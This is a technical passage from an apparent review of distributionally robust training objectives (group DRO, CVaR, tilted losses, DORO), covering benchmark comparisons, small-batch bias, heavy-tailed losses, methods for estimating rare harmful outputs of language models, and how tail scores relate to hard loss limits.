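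$$100\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-4.6)},\qquad \frac{100}{m}=\frac{1}{m/100}$$

In the first case the weight has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which hardly matters once margins are in the thousands. In the second it has the effect of dividing the margin by 100, which matters however large the margin is. Wang and colleagues prove that weights keep their influence on a linear classifier if the loss has a polynomial tail, as in the second case. In tests on neural networks with CelebA and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points.

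Zhai and colleagues accept this as one remedy. They also suggest better initialisation through pre-training, more data, and losses that enforce wider margins for smaller groups. Their theorems assume a linear or extremely wide model and training that continues indefinitely. Real networks satisfy neither assumption exactly, which may explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds with standard training. They answer the objection about early stopping by pointing to two large benchmark studies that found little or no advantage over ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping.

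### Ranking classifiers by their errors

CVaR and ERM also agree in a second situation, which has nothing to do with the size of the network. It arises when the engineer counts errors, so that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the error rate e is at most α, every error fits into the worst fraction α, and errors make up e/α of it. If e is larger, the worst fraction consists entirely of errors. Hence

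$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

So CVaR ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate until CVaR reaches 1, after which it can't distinguish them. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this, extending the previous section's result for χ² sets. Hu and colleagues conclude from that earlier result that an engineer who tunes a model's settings by its worst-case error rate will end up with the settings that have the lowest ordinary error rate.

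The running example shows how far error counts can diverge from the losses used in training. If the task has two classes, a model is wrong on any example where its cross-entropy is above 0.69, because it gave the right answer less than half the probability. A is then wrong on two examples, C on one and B on all ten, although B is only slightly wrong on most of them. At α = 0.2, the CVaR of the errors is 0.5 for C and 1 for A and B. At α = 0.1, it is 1 for all three, but B has the lowest CVaR of the cross-entropies despite being wrong on every example.

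Zhai and colleagues found that a classifier can lower its CVaR by choosing at random among several models. Suppose five models are each right on 90% of examples, and no two are wrong on the same example. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction gives at most a 20% chance of error on any example. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model with the same accuracy. They build such collections by training each new model on the examples that the existing ones get wrong, and report better tail performance on four benchmarks. The average number of errors stays the same, so this helps only if spreading errors across many examples is better than concentrating them on a few. That is plausible for a person who uses a speech recogniser every day, but less so for a one-off medical decision.

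Defining groups is another way to avoid this problem. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 examples, 20 of which belong to a minority group. Worst-group accuracy is 50% if all the errors fall on the minority and 90% if they are spread in proportion to group size. The CVaR of the errors is the same in both cases, but worst-group accuracy differs because the adversary in group DRO can reweight only whole groups, not individual errors.

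### Fixed weights in place of an adversary

If the adversary's final weights were known in advance, the engineer could perhaps skip the contest and train on a rebalanced data set. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show how close this is to being true. Let w* be a local minimum of the group DRO objective. Then some fixed set of weights λ satisfies

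$$\sum_{g}\lambda_g\nabla L_g(w^*)=0,\qquad \lambda_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\lambda_g=1$$

If no such weights existed, there would be a direction in which every group's loss fell. Moving in that direction would lower the largest loss, so w* couldn't have been a minimum.

For convex losses, w* therefore minimises the ordinary average loss on data reweighted by λ. For other losses, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero at w*, but w* may not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give a case with two groups where the DRO solution is a local maximum of the reweighted loss, so ordinary training would move away from it. Sagawa and colleagues give an example where DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, but they ask for more evidence.

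They also prove a converse, which concerns a version of group DRO with an allowance r_g for each group:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \{L_g(w)-r_g\}$$

Any local minimum of any weighted average is also a local minimum of this objective if each allowance equals the group's loss at that point. If the allowances for the two hospitals as first described are A's averages, 1.95 for the small hospital and 0.26 for the large one, the scores are 0 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.39 for C. Group DRO then selects A, as ERM does. With no allowances it selected C.

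The result therefore depends heavily on the allowances, and leaving them out can be a bad choice. If one group's pictures come from a poor camera, its loss will be the largest whatever the model does, and training may worsen results for every other group to make tiny gains on that one. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group to find the lowest loss achievable on that group, then using these losses as the allowances. This turns group DRO into a form of the regret objective described in the previous section. They add that if a group's lowest achievable loss is still unacceptable, using DRO is pointless, and the engineer should find out why the model does so badly on that group.

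### Simple balancing as a rival

Nobody knows the weights λ before solving the problem, but equal weight for every group is an obvious guess. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested it in two forms in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). One samples each group equally often. The other discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The table gives worst-group accuracy from their study and from the widest comparison by Sagawa and colleagues (2019), who also tuned the overfitting allowance for group DRO.

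| Method | Waterbirds, 2019 | Waterbirds, 2021 | CelebA, 2019 | CelebA, 2021 | MultiNLI, 2019 | MultiNLI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 85.5 | 47.8 | 79.7 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Equal draws from each group | 88.0 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| Discarding down to equal groups | – | 89.1 | – | 85.6 | – | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |

ERM's results changed the most between the two studies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, including the learning rate and batch size, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Wider tuning is the likely reason, which suggests that much of Group DRO's original advantage came from comparing it with a weak ERM baseline.

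On MultiNLI, group DRO kept its lead, at 11 points in the first study and 10 in the second, while balancing did little better than ERM or did worse. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too blunt for this data set. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so equalising the groups discards or neglects most of the data to remove a minor misleading feature. Group DRO can avoid this by shifting weight only as far as the losses require. On a fourth data set, of toxic online comments, both forms of balancing scored about 72% and group DRO scored 69.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

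Discarding data has an advantage over reweighting because it can move a maximum-margin boundary, which depends on which examples are present but not on their weights. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over the four data sets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for equal draws and 1.5 for discarding. An epoch took 5 minutes with discarding and 39 with group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding can also lower a support vector machine's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

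Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. Without group labels on the validation data, Idrissi and colleagues had to choose by average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy dropped by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. Both drops are about twice the 7-point difference between the two methods when both had the labels. An engineer who can get only a few group labels should probably use them for validation.

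### Group DRO in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still a standard method to compare against, usually alongside last-layer retraining, which trains a network with ERM and then refits only its final layer on group-balanced data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models better than last-layer retraining did, and attributes this to the fact that group DRO can change every layer. Most of the training sets had only 800 examples, so the ranking may not hold for large ones. Group DRO also took longer to converge, and in one case it helped minority groups while accuracy for the majority fell.

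Newer methods have better reported results on the original benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds a regulariser that acts on the network's internal representation of each input. This method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other data sets, in a comparison that included group DRO and last-layer retraining. The result is consistent with the theory that regularisation determines which network training produces, among those that fit the data equally well. Every method's final model was chosen by worst-group accuracy, so this comparison also relied on group labels for validation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) instead keeps the DRO framework and replaces the simple set of group mixtures with a hierarchical one.

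Other recent work addresses the instability of the moving weights. According to *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), group DRO is highly sensitive early in training to the random starting point and to noisy examples in small groups. The paper's method keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs and lets them move only once the classifier has stabilised. Wrong labels are a danger throughout training, since a mislabelled example in a group of 56 can raise the whole group's loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses misleading features and wrong labels together. The closest existing method in its comparison first corrects suspect labels by looking at similar examples, then retrains the last layer.

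## Estimating the tail from limited data

The tail, like a minority group, contains few examples. With 10,000 training examples and α = 0.01, CVaR depends on the 100 with the highest loss, and a batch of 100 contains only one of them on average. CVaR estimates from small batches are too low on average, and the rarest failures may not appear in the data at all.

### Why a small batch underestimates CVaR

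The simplest way to train on CVaR is to draw a batch, find the worst fraction α of its losses and update the model on those examples. Take model A, whose CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.95, and draw five of its ten examples at random with replacement. A fifth of five is one, so each batch's CVaR is its largest loss. A batch with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 has a CVaR of 0.9, while a batch that contains the loss of 3.0 has a CVaR of 3.0, which happens 41% of the time. The average over all possible batches is 1.60, below the true value of 1.95.

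The errors don't cancel because each batch's tail holds only one loss. A batch that misses the loss of 3.0 has a smaller loss in its tail, while a batch that contains both 3.0 and 0.9, or 3.0 twice, counts only one 3.0. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, each batch uses the threshold η that minimises the result for its own losses, whereas the true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data. The average of the separate minimums can't exceed the minimum of the average, so the batch estimates can't exceed the true CVaR on average.

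The size of the bias differs between models, so it can change which one training prefers. These are the average batch CVaRs at α = 0.2:

| Batch size | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.705 | A |
| 10 | 1.753 | 0.897 | 0.902 | B |
| 50 | 1.902 | 0.927 | 0.924 | C |
| Exact CVaR | 1.950 | 0.950 | 0.925 | C |

With a batch of one, the method is ERM. B scores slightly better than C with batches of ten, even though C has the lower CVaR.

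Levy and colleagues bound the bias. If all losses lie between 0 and M, then for batches of size n

$$0\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathbb{E}[\text{batch CVaR}]\ \le\ \frac{K M}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}$$

where K is a numerical constant. The product αn is the expected number of tail examples in the batch, so halving the bound takes a batch four times as large, and a tail a tenth the size takes a batch ten times as large. The bias can really be this big when losses take only two values, as error counts do. If the losses are spread smoothly around the threshold, it shrinks like 1/n, whatever the value of α.

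### The cost of training on the tail

For convex losses, ERM needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients to get within ε of the best possible objective value, regardless of the size of the data set or model. Levy and colleagues prove that CVaR needs on the order of 1/(αε²), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method based on randomly drawn examples can do better in general. At α = 0.01 that is a hundred times as many gradients as ERM needs, intuitively because only one random example in a hundred carries information about the tail.

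Training on the worst losses in each batch requires only this amount of computation if the losses are smooth enough. Levy and colleagues avoid the smoothness condition by occasionally drawing a much larger batch and comparing its gradient with the average gradient of its two halves. They scale up the difference to account for how rarely they draw these larger batches, then use it to correct the bias that small batches introduce. In their experiments, the extra noise made this method slower than training on ordinary batches.

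Joint descent on the model and the threshold η avoids the bias, because every batch uses the same η. But it is noisy, because only examples with losses above η update the model, each with 1/α times its ERM weight. At α = 0.01, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such example, and the step then changes only η. Curi and colleagues had to use much smaller learning rates to prevent numerical overflow. In one of their neural-network tests, ERM reached 85% training accuracy after nine passes through the data, while joint descent never exceeded 70%.

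Their own method, ADA-CVaR, instead changes how often it draws each example. It keeps a weight for every example, all equal at first, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an example i with its current probability qᵢ.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on that example, without rescaling.
3. Multiply the example's weight by exp(sℓᵢ/qᵢ), where s is a step size. Dividing by qᵢ compensates for drawing some examples less often than others.
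4. Convert the weights into new probabilities, none of them above 1/(αN), where N is the number of training examples.

The last step keeps the probabilities within the limit that defines CVaR's adversary. Training therefore starts as ERM and gradually shifts towards the tail, with gradients of normal size throughout. In the same test, this method reached 85% after seven passes. The drawback is that an example's current loss is known only when the example is drawn, so the number of steps that the theory requires grows with the data set.

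The table compares the theoretical costs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives each cost as a multiple of ERM's for α = 0.01 and a million examples.

| Method | Gradients for accuracy ε | Multiple of ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data set at every step | N/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Worst losses in each batch | 1/(αε²), under conditions | 100 |
| Joint descent on model and η | 1/(α²ε²) | 10,000 |
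| Adaptive sampling | N/ε² | 1,000,000 |

These guarantees are for the worst case. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive sampling, despite its weaker guarantee, performs better than joint descent in practice.

However, a low CVaR doesn't prove that a method worked. Curi and colleagues found that on several classification tasks, joint descent had the lowest CVaR but poor accuracy, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all the classes. In a task with two classes, a model that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every input, so its CVaR is 0.69 at any α. At α = 0.2, that is lower than the CVaR of A, B or C in the running example, although the model has learned nothing. On Curi and colleagues' tasks, adaptive sampling matched ERM's accuracy and had a lower CVaR.

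### Batches on ImageNet and digits

Levy and colleagues tested batch training with CVaR and two χ² objectives. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One data set was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. Training on the full data set at every step took 27 to 36 times as many gradient computations to get within 2% of the best score on ImageNet as training on batches of 50 to 5,000 examples. On the digits, it took 9 to 16 times as many.

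The bias in the trained models was small for almost every batch size above ten, much smaller than the theory allows. Levy and colleagues checked that the batch scores were about as biased as predicted, but the models that minimised them were close to the models that minimised the true objective. A biased score is good enough for training if its minimum is in the right place.

With a penalised χ² objective, batches of ten never got within 2% of the best score on the digits. On ImageNet, they took 850 minutes, compared with 16.5 minutes for batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes for the full data set. Small batches are slower because they leave most of the computer's parallel capacity idle and add overhead at every step.

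The benefit of the robust objectives also depended on the data. On the digits, they cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with a negligible effect on average loss. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

### Wrong labels and DORO

Larger batches don't help if the largest losses come from wrong labels, which a tail objective can't distinguish from hard examples.

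In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to predict who would reoffend, using COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. CVaR and χ²-DRO gave lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch even though the training loss fell steadily. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ERM. After that, both methods trained stably.

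This is weak evidence about wrong labels, because the deleted fifth of the data probably included many hard but correctly labelled examples. In a more convincing second test, flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random made ERM slightly worse, but made CVaR and χ²-DRO much worse and unstable again.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, drops the largest fraction ε, and computes CVaR or χ²-DRO on the rest. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2, it drops the 3.0 from model A's ten losses. The worst 20% of the remaining nine is 1.8 examples, so the score is (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8 = 0.72 instead of 1.95. This is an improvement if the example with the 3.0 loss was mislabelled, but if its label was right, the new score omits A's one serious failure.

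Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on the CelebA pictures of celebrities, and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
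| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO helped most clearly with CVaR on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points and average accuracy by 10. With χ²-DRO on CelebA, average accuracy fell and the small rise in worst-group accuracy was well within the margin of error, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all data sets. Training with DORO also remained less stable than with ERM. For CVaR on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to the next was 21 points without DORO, 17 with it and 9 with ERM.

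The method didn't use group labels in training, but the researchers used them on validation data to choose the final models and the values of α and ε. They also tried choosing models without group labels, for example by lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory way and left the question open.

Choosing ε is difficult for the same reason. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. But the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so at ε = 0.01, a setting they used in several tests, DORO could ignore the whole group if its losses were the highest. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can protect unknown groups and still resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer, but that answer holds only where outliers have higher losses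 than the groups that need protection.

### Scarce and heavy tails

Even with correct labels, a few extreme losses can make CVaR hard to estimate. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses, though rare, are common enough to make some averages, such as the variance, infinite. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. For n training examples, and apart from logarithmic factors, the trained model's CVaR then exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

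$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

With λ = 1, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as much, and with λ = 0.25 it takes 32 times. No method can improve on these rates without stronger assumptions.

Estimating CVaR involves a source of error that estimating an ordinary average doesn't, because the threshold, VaR, also has to be estimated from the data. If few losses lie near the threshold, a tiny change in the distribution can move it a long way. Model A has no losses between 0.5 and 0.9, so its VaR drops from 0.9 at α = 0.19 to 0.5 at α = 0.21. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that a large data set doesn't remove this sensitivity if the true distribution has such a gap.

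A single example can also decide which model looks best. Suppose the last loss in each of the three lists comes from the same example. At α = 0.1, B is best when that example is included. Without it, the largest losses are 0.9 for A and B and 0.65 for C, so C is best.

Mulumudi and colleagues construct a heavy-tailed case in which one of two models has the lower true CVaR, yet adding or removing one observation can change which model training selects. This happens with probability at least of order n^(−λ)/(log n)². With λ = 0.5 and a million examples, this lower bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ multiplied by an unknown constant. The result rules out a general guarantee of stability, but it doesn't show that such reversals are common.

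Robust estimators can reduce the influence of extreme losses. Holland and Haress estimate the threshold from half of the data and the average loss above it from the other half. They suggest estimating the average with methods such as the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the results. If the variance is finite and the losses near the threshold are neither too sparse nor too concentrated, the error is of order 1/(α√n), even with heavy tails.

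Mulumudi and colleagues combine the median of means with a cap on extreme losses, which also protects against a limited share of corrupted data. They say their estimator isn't practical for models with many parameters. Both methods limit the effect of a single extreme loss, whether or not it is genuine. If only one block in ten contains a real failure, it may barely change the median.

### Failures that were never sampled

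Robust estimators and larger batches can only work with the failures that the data contain. Suppose a language model fails on one output in 100,000. The chance that 100,000 independent outputs contain no failure is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

Now suppose each failure has a loss of 1,000 and every other output has a loss of at most 1. At α = 0.001, failures make up 1% of the tail, so the true CVaR is between 10 and 11. The estimate from a sample with one failure is also in that range, but if the sample has no failures, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is at most 1.

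Reweighting the sample can't correct for failures that are missing from it, because they have no weight to increase. A Wasserstein set can include inputs outside the sample, but only ones near those in the data.

A sample with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If 100,000 outputs contain none, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A rate near that limit would produce about 30,000 failures in a billion requests.

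Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, describe the same barrier in planning problems, such as supplying enough electricity to meet demand almost all the time. Without assumptions about the distribution, nobody can use N observations to identify a plan that fails with a probability below 1/N. In a transport example with 1,000 observations, they looked for the cheapest plan that met a target failure rate in the sample. For every target below 1%, the resulting plan's true failure rate was well above the target and never fell below 0.1%.

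### Searching, reweighting and extrapolating

Adversarial search tries inputs that seem likely to cause failures. The engineer can add the failures it finds to the training data, where a tail objective can act on them. This relies on the search reaching the failures that matter. The search also doesn't measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use, so the engineer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

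*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents a method that searches for severe responses and estimates their probability. The program samples prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the fraction with the most severe responses, and generates variations whose responses are at least as severe. It then repeats this with a higher severity threshold. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, a level of severity that takes five rounds to reach has a probability of about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

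The researchers measured excessively long and repetitive responses this way, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. The method needs a graded measure of severity, so it is less suited to failures that have no milder forms. The prompts are also artificial token sequences, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create such a model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. For k outputs xᵢ drawn from the altered model, the estimated probability of harm is

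$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where p and q are the probabilities of the output under the original and altered models, and h is 1 if a judge (here another model) considers the output harmful and 0 otherwise. An output that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model counts for one ten-thousandth.

With this method, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that can lead to harmful answers. When they took Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable output for each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one.

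The method requires access to the model's internals, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful output that the original can. If the alteration doesn't make a failure more common, a small sample will probably still miss it. The judge must also be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate will settle near one in 1,000 even if the true rate is far lower. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

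Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the sample by assuming that the tail continues regularly. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line predicts how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

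Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the straight line continues, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have p = 10^(−4.5), or about one in 32,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 2,400.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and the test must be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds. The forecasts also depend on queries in deployment coming from the same distribution as the test queries,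 so they give no information about new kinds of request that users might start making.

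## Why tail objectives are a single number, and what that leaves out

A tail objective reduces all of a model's losses to one number, which makes models easy to compare and train. But even when there is enough data to compute that number exactly, a model with a good score can still have a loss that nobody would accept. The score also doesn't show, on its own, whether the best available model is good enough.

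### What a single number makes easy

Suppose the losses of A, B and C come from the same ten examples in the same order. A does better than B on the first eight examples and C does better than B on the first nine, but both do worse than B on the tenth. In multi-objective optimisation, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If each example counts as a goal, none of these three models dominates another. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, call such solutions incomparable.

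A scalar objective makes models A, B and C comparable. CVaR at α = 0.2 ranks C first, B second and A third, and it could rank any number of other models the same way. Since losses can't be negative, neither can these scores, so there is always a lowest value to aim for, even if training only approaches it. The engineer doesn't need to know beforehand what loss is achievable.

Tail objectives also suit ordinary gradient descent, because an engineer can keep most of the software used for ERM and change only the weights on the examples. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that each step of gradient descent on the full data set shrinks the gap to the best tilted loss by at least a fixed proportion. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the tilt parameter t when t is large.

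### A better score with a broken limit

CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.925 for C and 0.95 for B, so an engineer who minimises it chooses C. If the limit on every loss is 1.0, that is the wrong choice, because C has a loss of 1.2 and B has none above 1.0. CVaR averages the losses within the tail, so C's second-worst loss of 0.65 offsets its worst one, whereas a limit on every loss applies to each loss separately.

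The next table compares this choice with that of an engineer who minimises the mean subject to a limit c on every loss.

| Limit c | Lowest CVaR (α = 0.2) | Lowest mean within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | C | No model |
| 0.95 | C | No model |
| 1.0 | C | B |
| 1.2 | C | C |
| 3.0 | C | A |

The middle column never changes because c isn't part of the CVaR objective. Setting α to 0.1 would put B in every row. That would be right at a limit of 1.0, but at 1.2 and 3.0 the engineer would accept a higher mean for protection that the limit doesn't require.

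At a limit of 0.8, minimising CVaR still returns C, with no indication that no model can meet the limit. The engineer could work this out if 0.925 were known to be the lowest CVaR any model can reach, because a model's largest loss is never below its CVaR. But gradient descent on a neural network can't establish that a value is the lowest possible. At a limit of 0.95, C's CVaR is below the limit even though each of the three models has a loss above it.

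### What a low score guarantees

A low tail score does limit the largest loss, but only loosely. Let N be the number of examples, and suppose αN is a whole number. The tail then contains αN losses, which add up to αN × CVaR. If no loss is negative, the largest can't exceed this total:

$$\max_i \ell_i\ \le\ \alpha N\times\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

For the tilted loss, rearranging the lower bound from the section on tilting gives

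$$\max_i \ell_i\ \le\ R_t+\frac{\log N}{t}$$

This is also the inequality between CVaR and entropic value-at-risk at α = 1/N, where CVaR equals the maximum. The bounds for B and C are:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual largest loss | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Bound from CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Bound from tilting, t = 1 | 3.06 | 3.02 |
| Bound from tilting, t = 5 | 1.24 | 1.29 |

None of these bounds is low enough to show that B meets a limit of 1.0. Two of the three are lower for C than for B, although C's largest loss is higher.

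The engineer can tighten the CVaR bound by using the VaR as well. Each of the other αN − 1 losses in the tail is at least the VaR, so

$$\max_i \ell_i\ \le\ \alpha N\times\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-(\alpha N-1)\times\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$$

This gives 1.2 for both models. It is exact for C, but still doesn't show that B is the one that meets the limit.

The CVaR bound gets much weaker as the data set grows. With a million examples and α = 0.01, a CVaR of 0.5 allows a single loss of up to 5,000. The tilting bound weakens more slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of N. At t = 5, the allowance added to the tilted loss rises from 0.46 for ten examples to 2.76 for a million.

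These bounds matter to a customer or regulator who sees only the score. An engineer who has the individual training losses doesn't need them, because they can find the largest loss directly. The bounds apply only to the examples used to compute the score.

### The limit as an output

Minimising the largest loss looks closer to imposing a limit, and it can be written with explicit constraints:

$$\min_{w,\gamma}\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(w)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } i$$

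For any fixed model, the smallest γ that satisfies the constraints is its largest loss. In the running example, the solution is B with γ = 1.0. The constraints have the same form as a hard limit c on every loss, except that the engineer sets c and the optimisation determines γ. The problem is always feasible, because γ can rise until some model satisfies the constraints.

Ramirez and colleagues observe that minimising the maximum in effect finds the tightest limit that any model can meet. This differs from meeting a chosen limit. If losses of up to 1.2 are acceptable, minimising γ still selects B, even though C has a lower mean. If the limit is 0.8, minimising γ selects a model that breaks it.

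CVaR has hidden constraints too. The threshold formula is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,\eta,s}\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(w)\le\eta+s_i,\quad s_i\ge 0$$

where sᵢ is the amount by which example i may exceed the threshold. For C at α = 0.2, the solution is η = 0.65, with an excess of 0.55 on the tenth example and none on the others. Here the optimisation chooses both the threshold and the permitted excesses.

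A small change to the first of these problems tests whether any model meets a chosen limit c. Each constraint becomes ℓᵢ ≤ c + γ, and we minimise γ, which may be negative. If the lowest γ is zero or less, some model meets the limit. Otherwise, the lowest γ is the least we would have to raise the limit for some model to meet it. At c = 0.8, the solution is model B with γ = 0.2. This is a simple case of what *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) calls the goal attainment method.

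A scalar objective can include a limit if the engineer puts one in. In the extreme case, the objective equals the mean loss when every loss is within a limit c, and infinity otherwise. Minimising it is the same as imposing the hard constraint, but gradient descent can't use it to bring a model back within the limit, because all models that break the limit have the same infinite score.

Ramirez and colleagues study a softer version, which relaxes each example's limit by as little as possible. They prove that this is equivalent to minimising

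$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-c)_+^2$$

At c = 0.8, the scores are 4.85 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.16 for C. B is best, but its non-zero score shows it still misses the limit. At c = 1.2, B and C both score zero.

A scalar objective may train a network differently from a constrained formulation, even when the two have the same best solutions in theory. On CIFAR-10, Ramirez and colleagues limited each example's loss to 0.51, which requires a probability of about 60% for the correct label. Networks trained directly on the scalar objective reached 88% test accuracy. Training on the same relaxed problem with Lagrange multipliers, which raise an example's weight while it violates its limit, gave 92%, and ERM gave 93%.

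### Attitude to risk and acceptable level

Like a larger ρ, a smaller α or a larger t gives large losses more weight without limiting how large a loss may be. If every loss in the running example rose by 5, all the tail scores would also rise by 5. CVaR at α = 0.2 would still select C, although none of the three models would meet even a limit of 3.0.

Robust satisficing is an alternative that starts from an acceptable level. The engineer chooses a target τ for the expected loss instead of a size ρ for the uncertainty set, and solves

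$$\min_{w,\,k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)]\le\tau+k\,D(Q,P)\ \text{ for every } Q$$

The expected loss under a distribution Q may exceed the target τ by at most k times the distance between Q and the training distribution P. A small k means that performance deteriorates slowly as conditions change. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which applies the method to a seller with a revenue target, points out that the problem is feasible only if the target is attainable under the reference distribution. Here, that means at least one model must have a mean training loss of at most τ.

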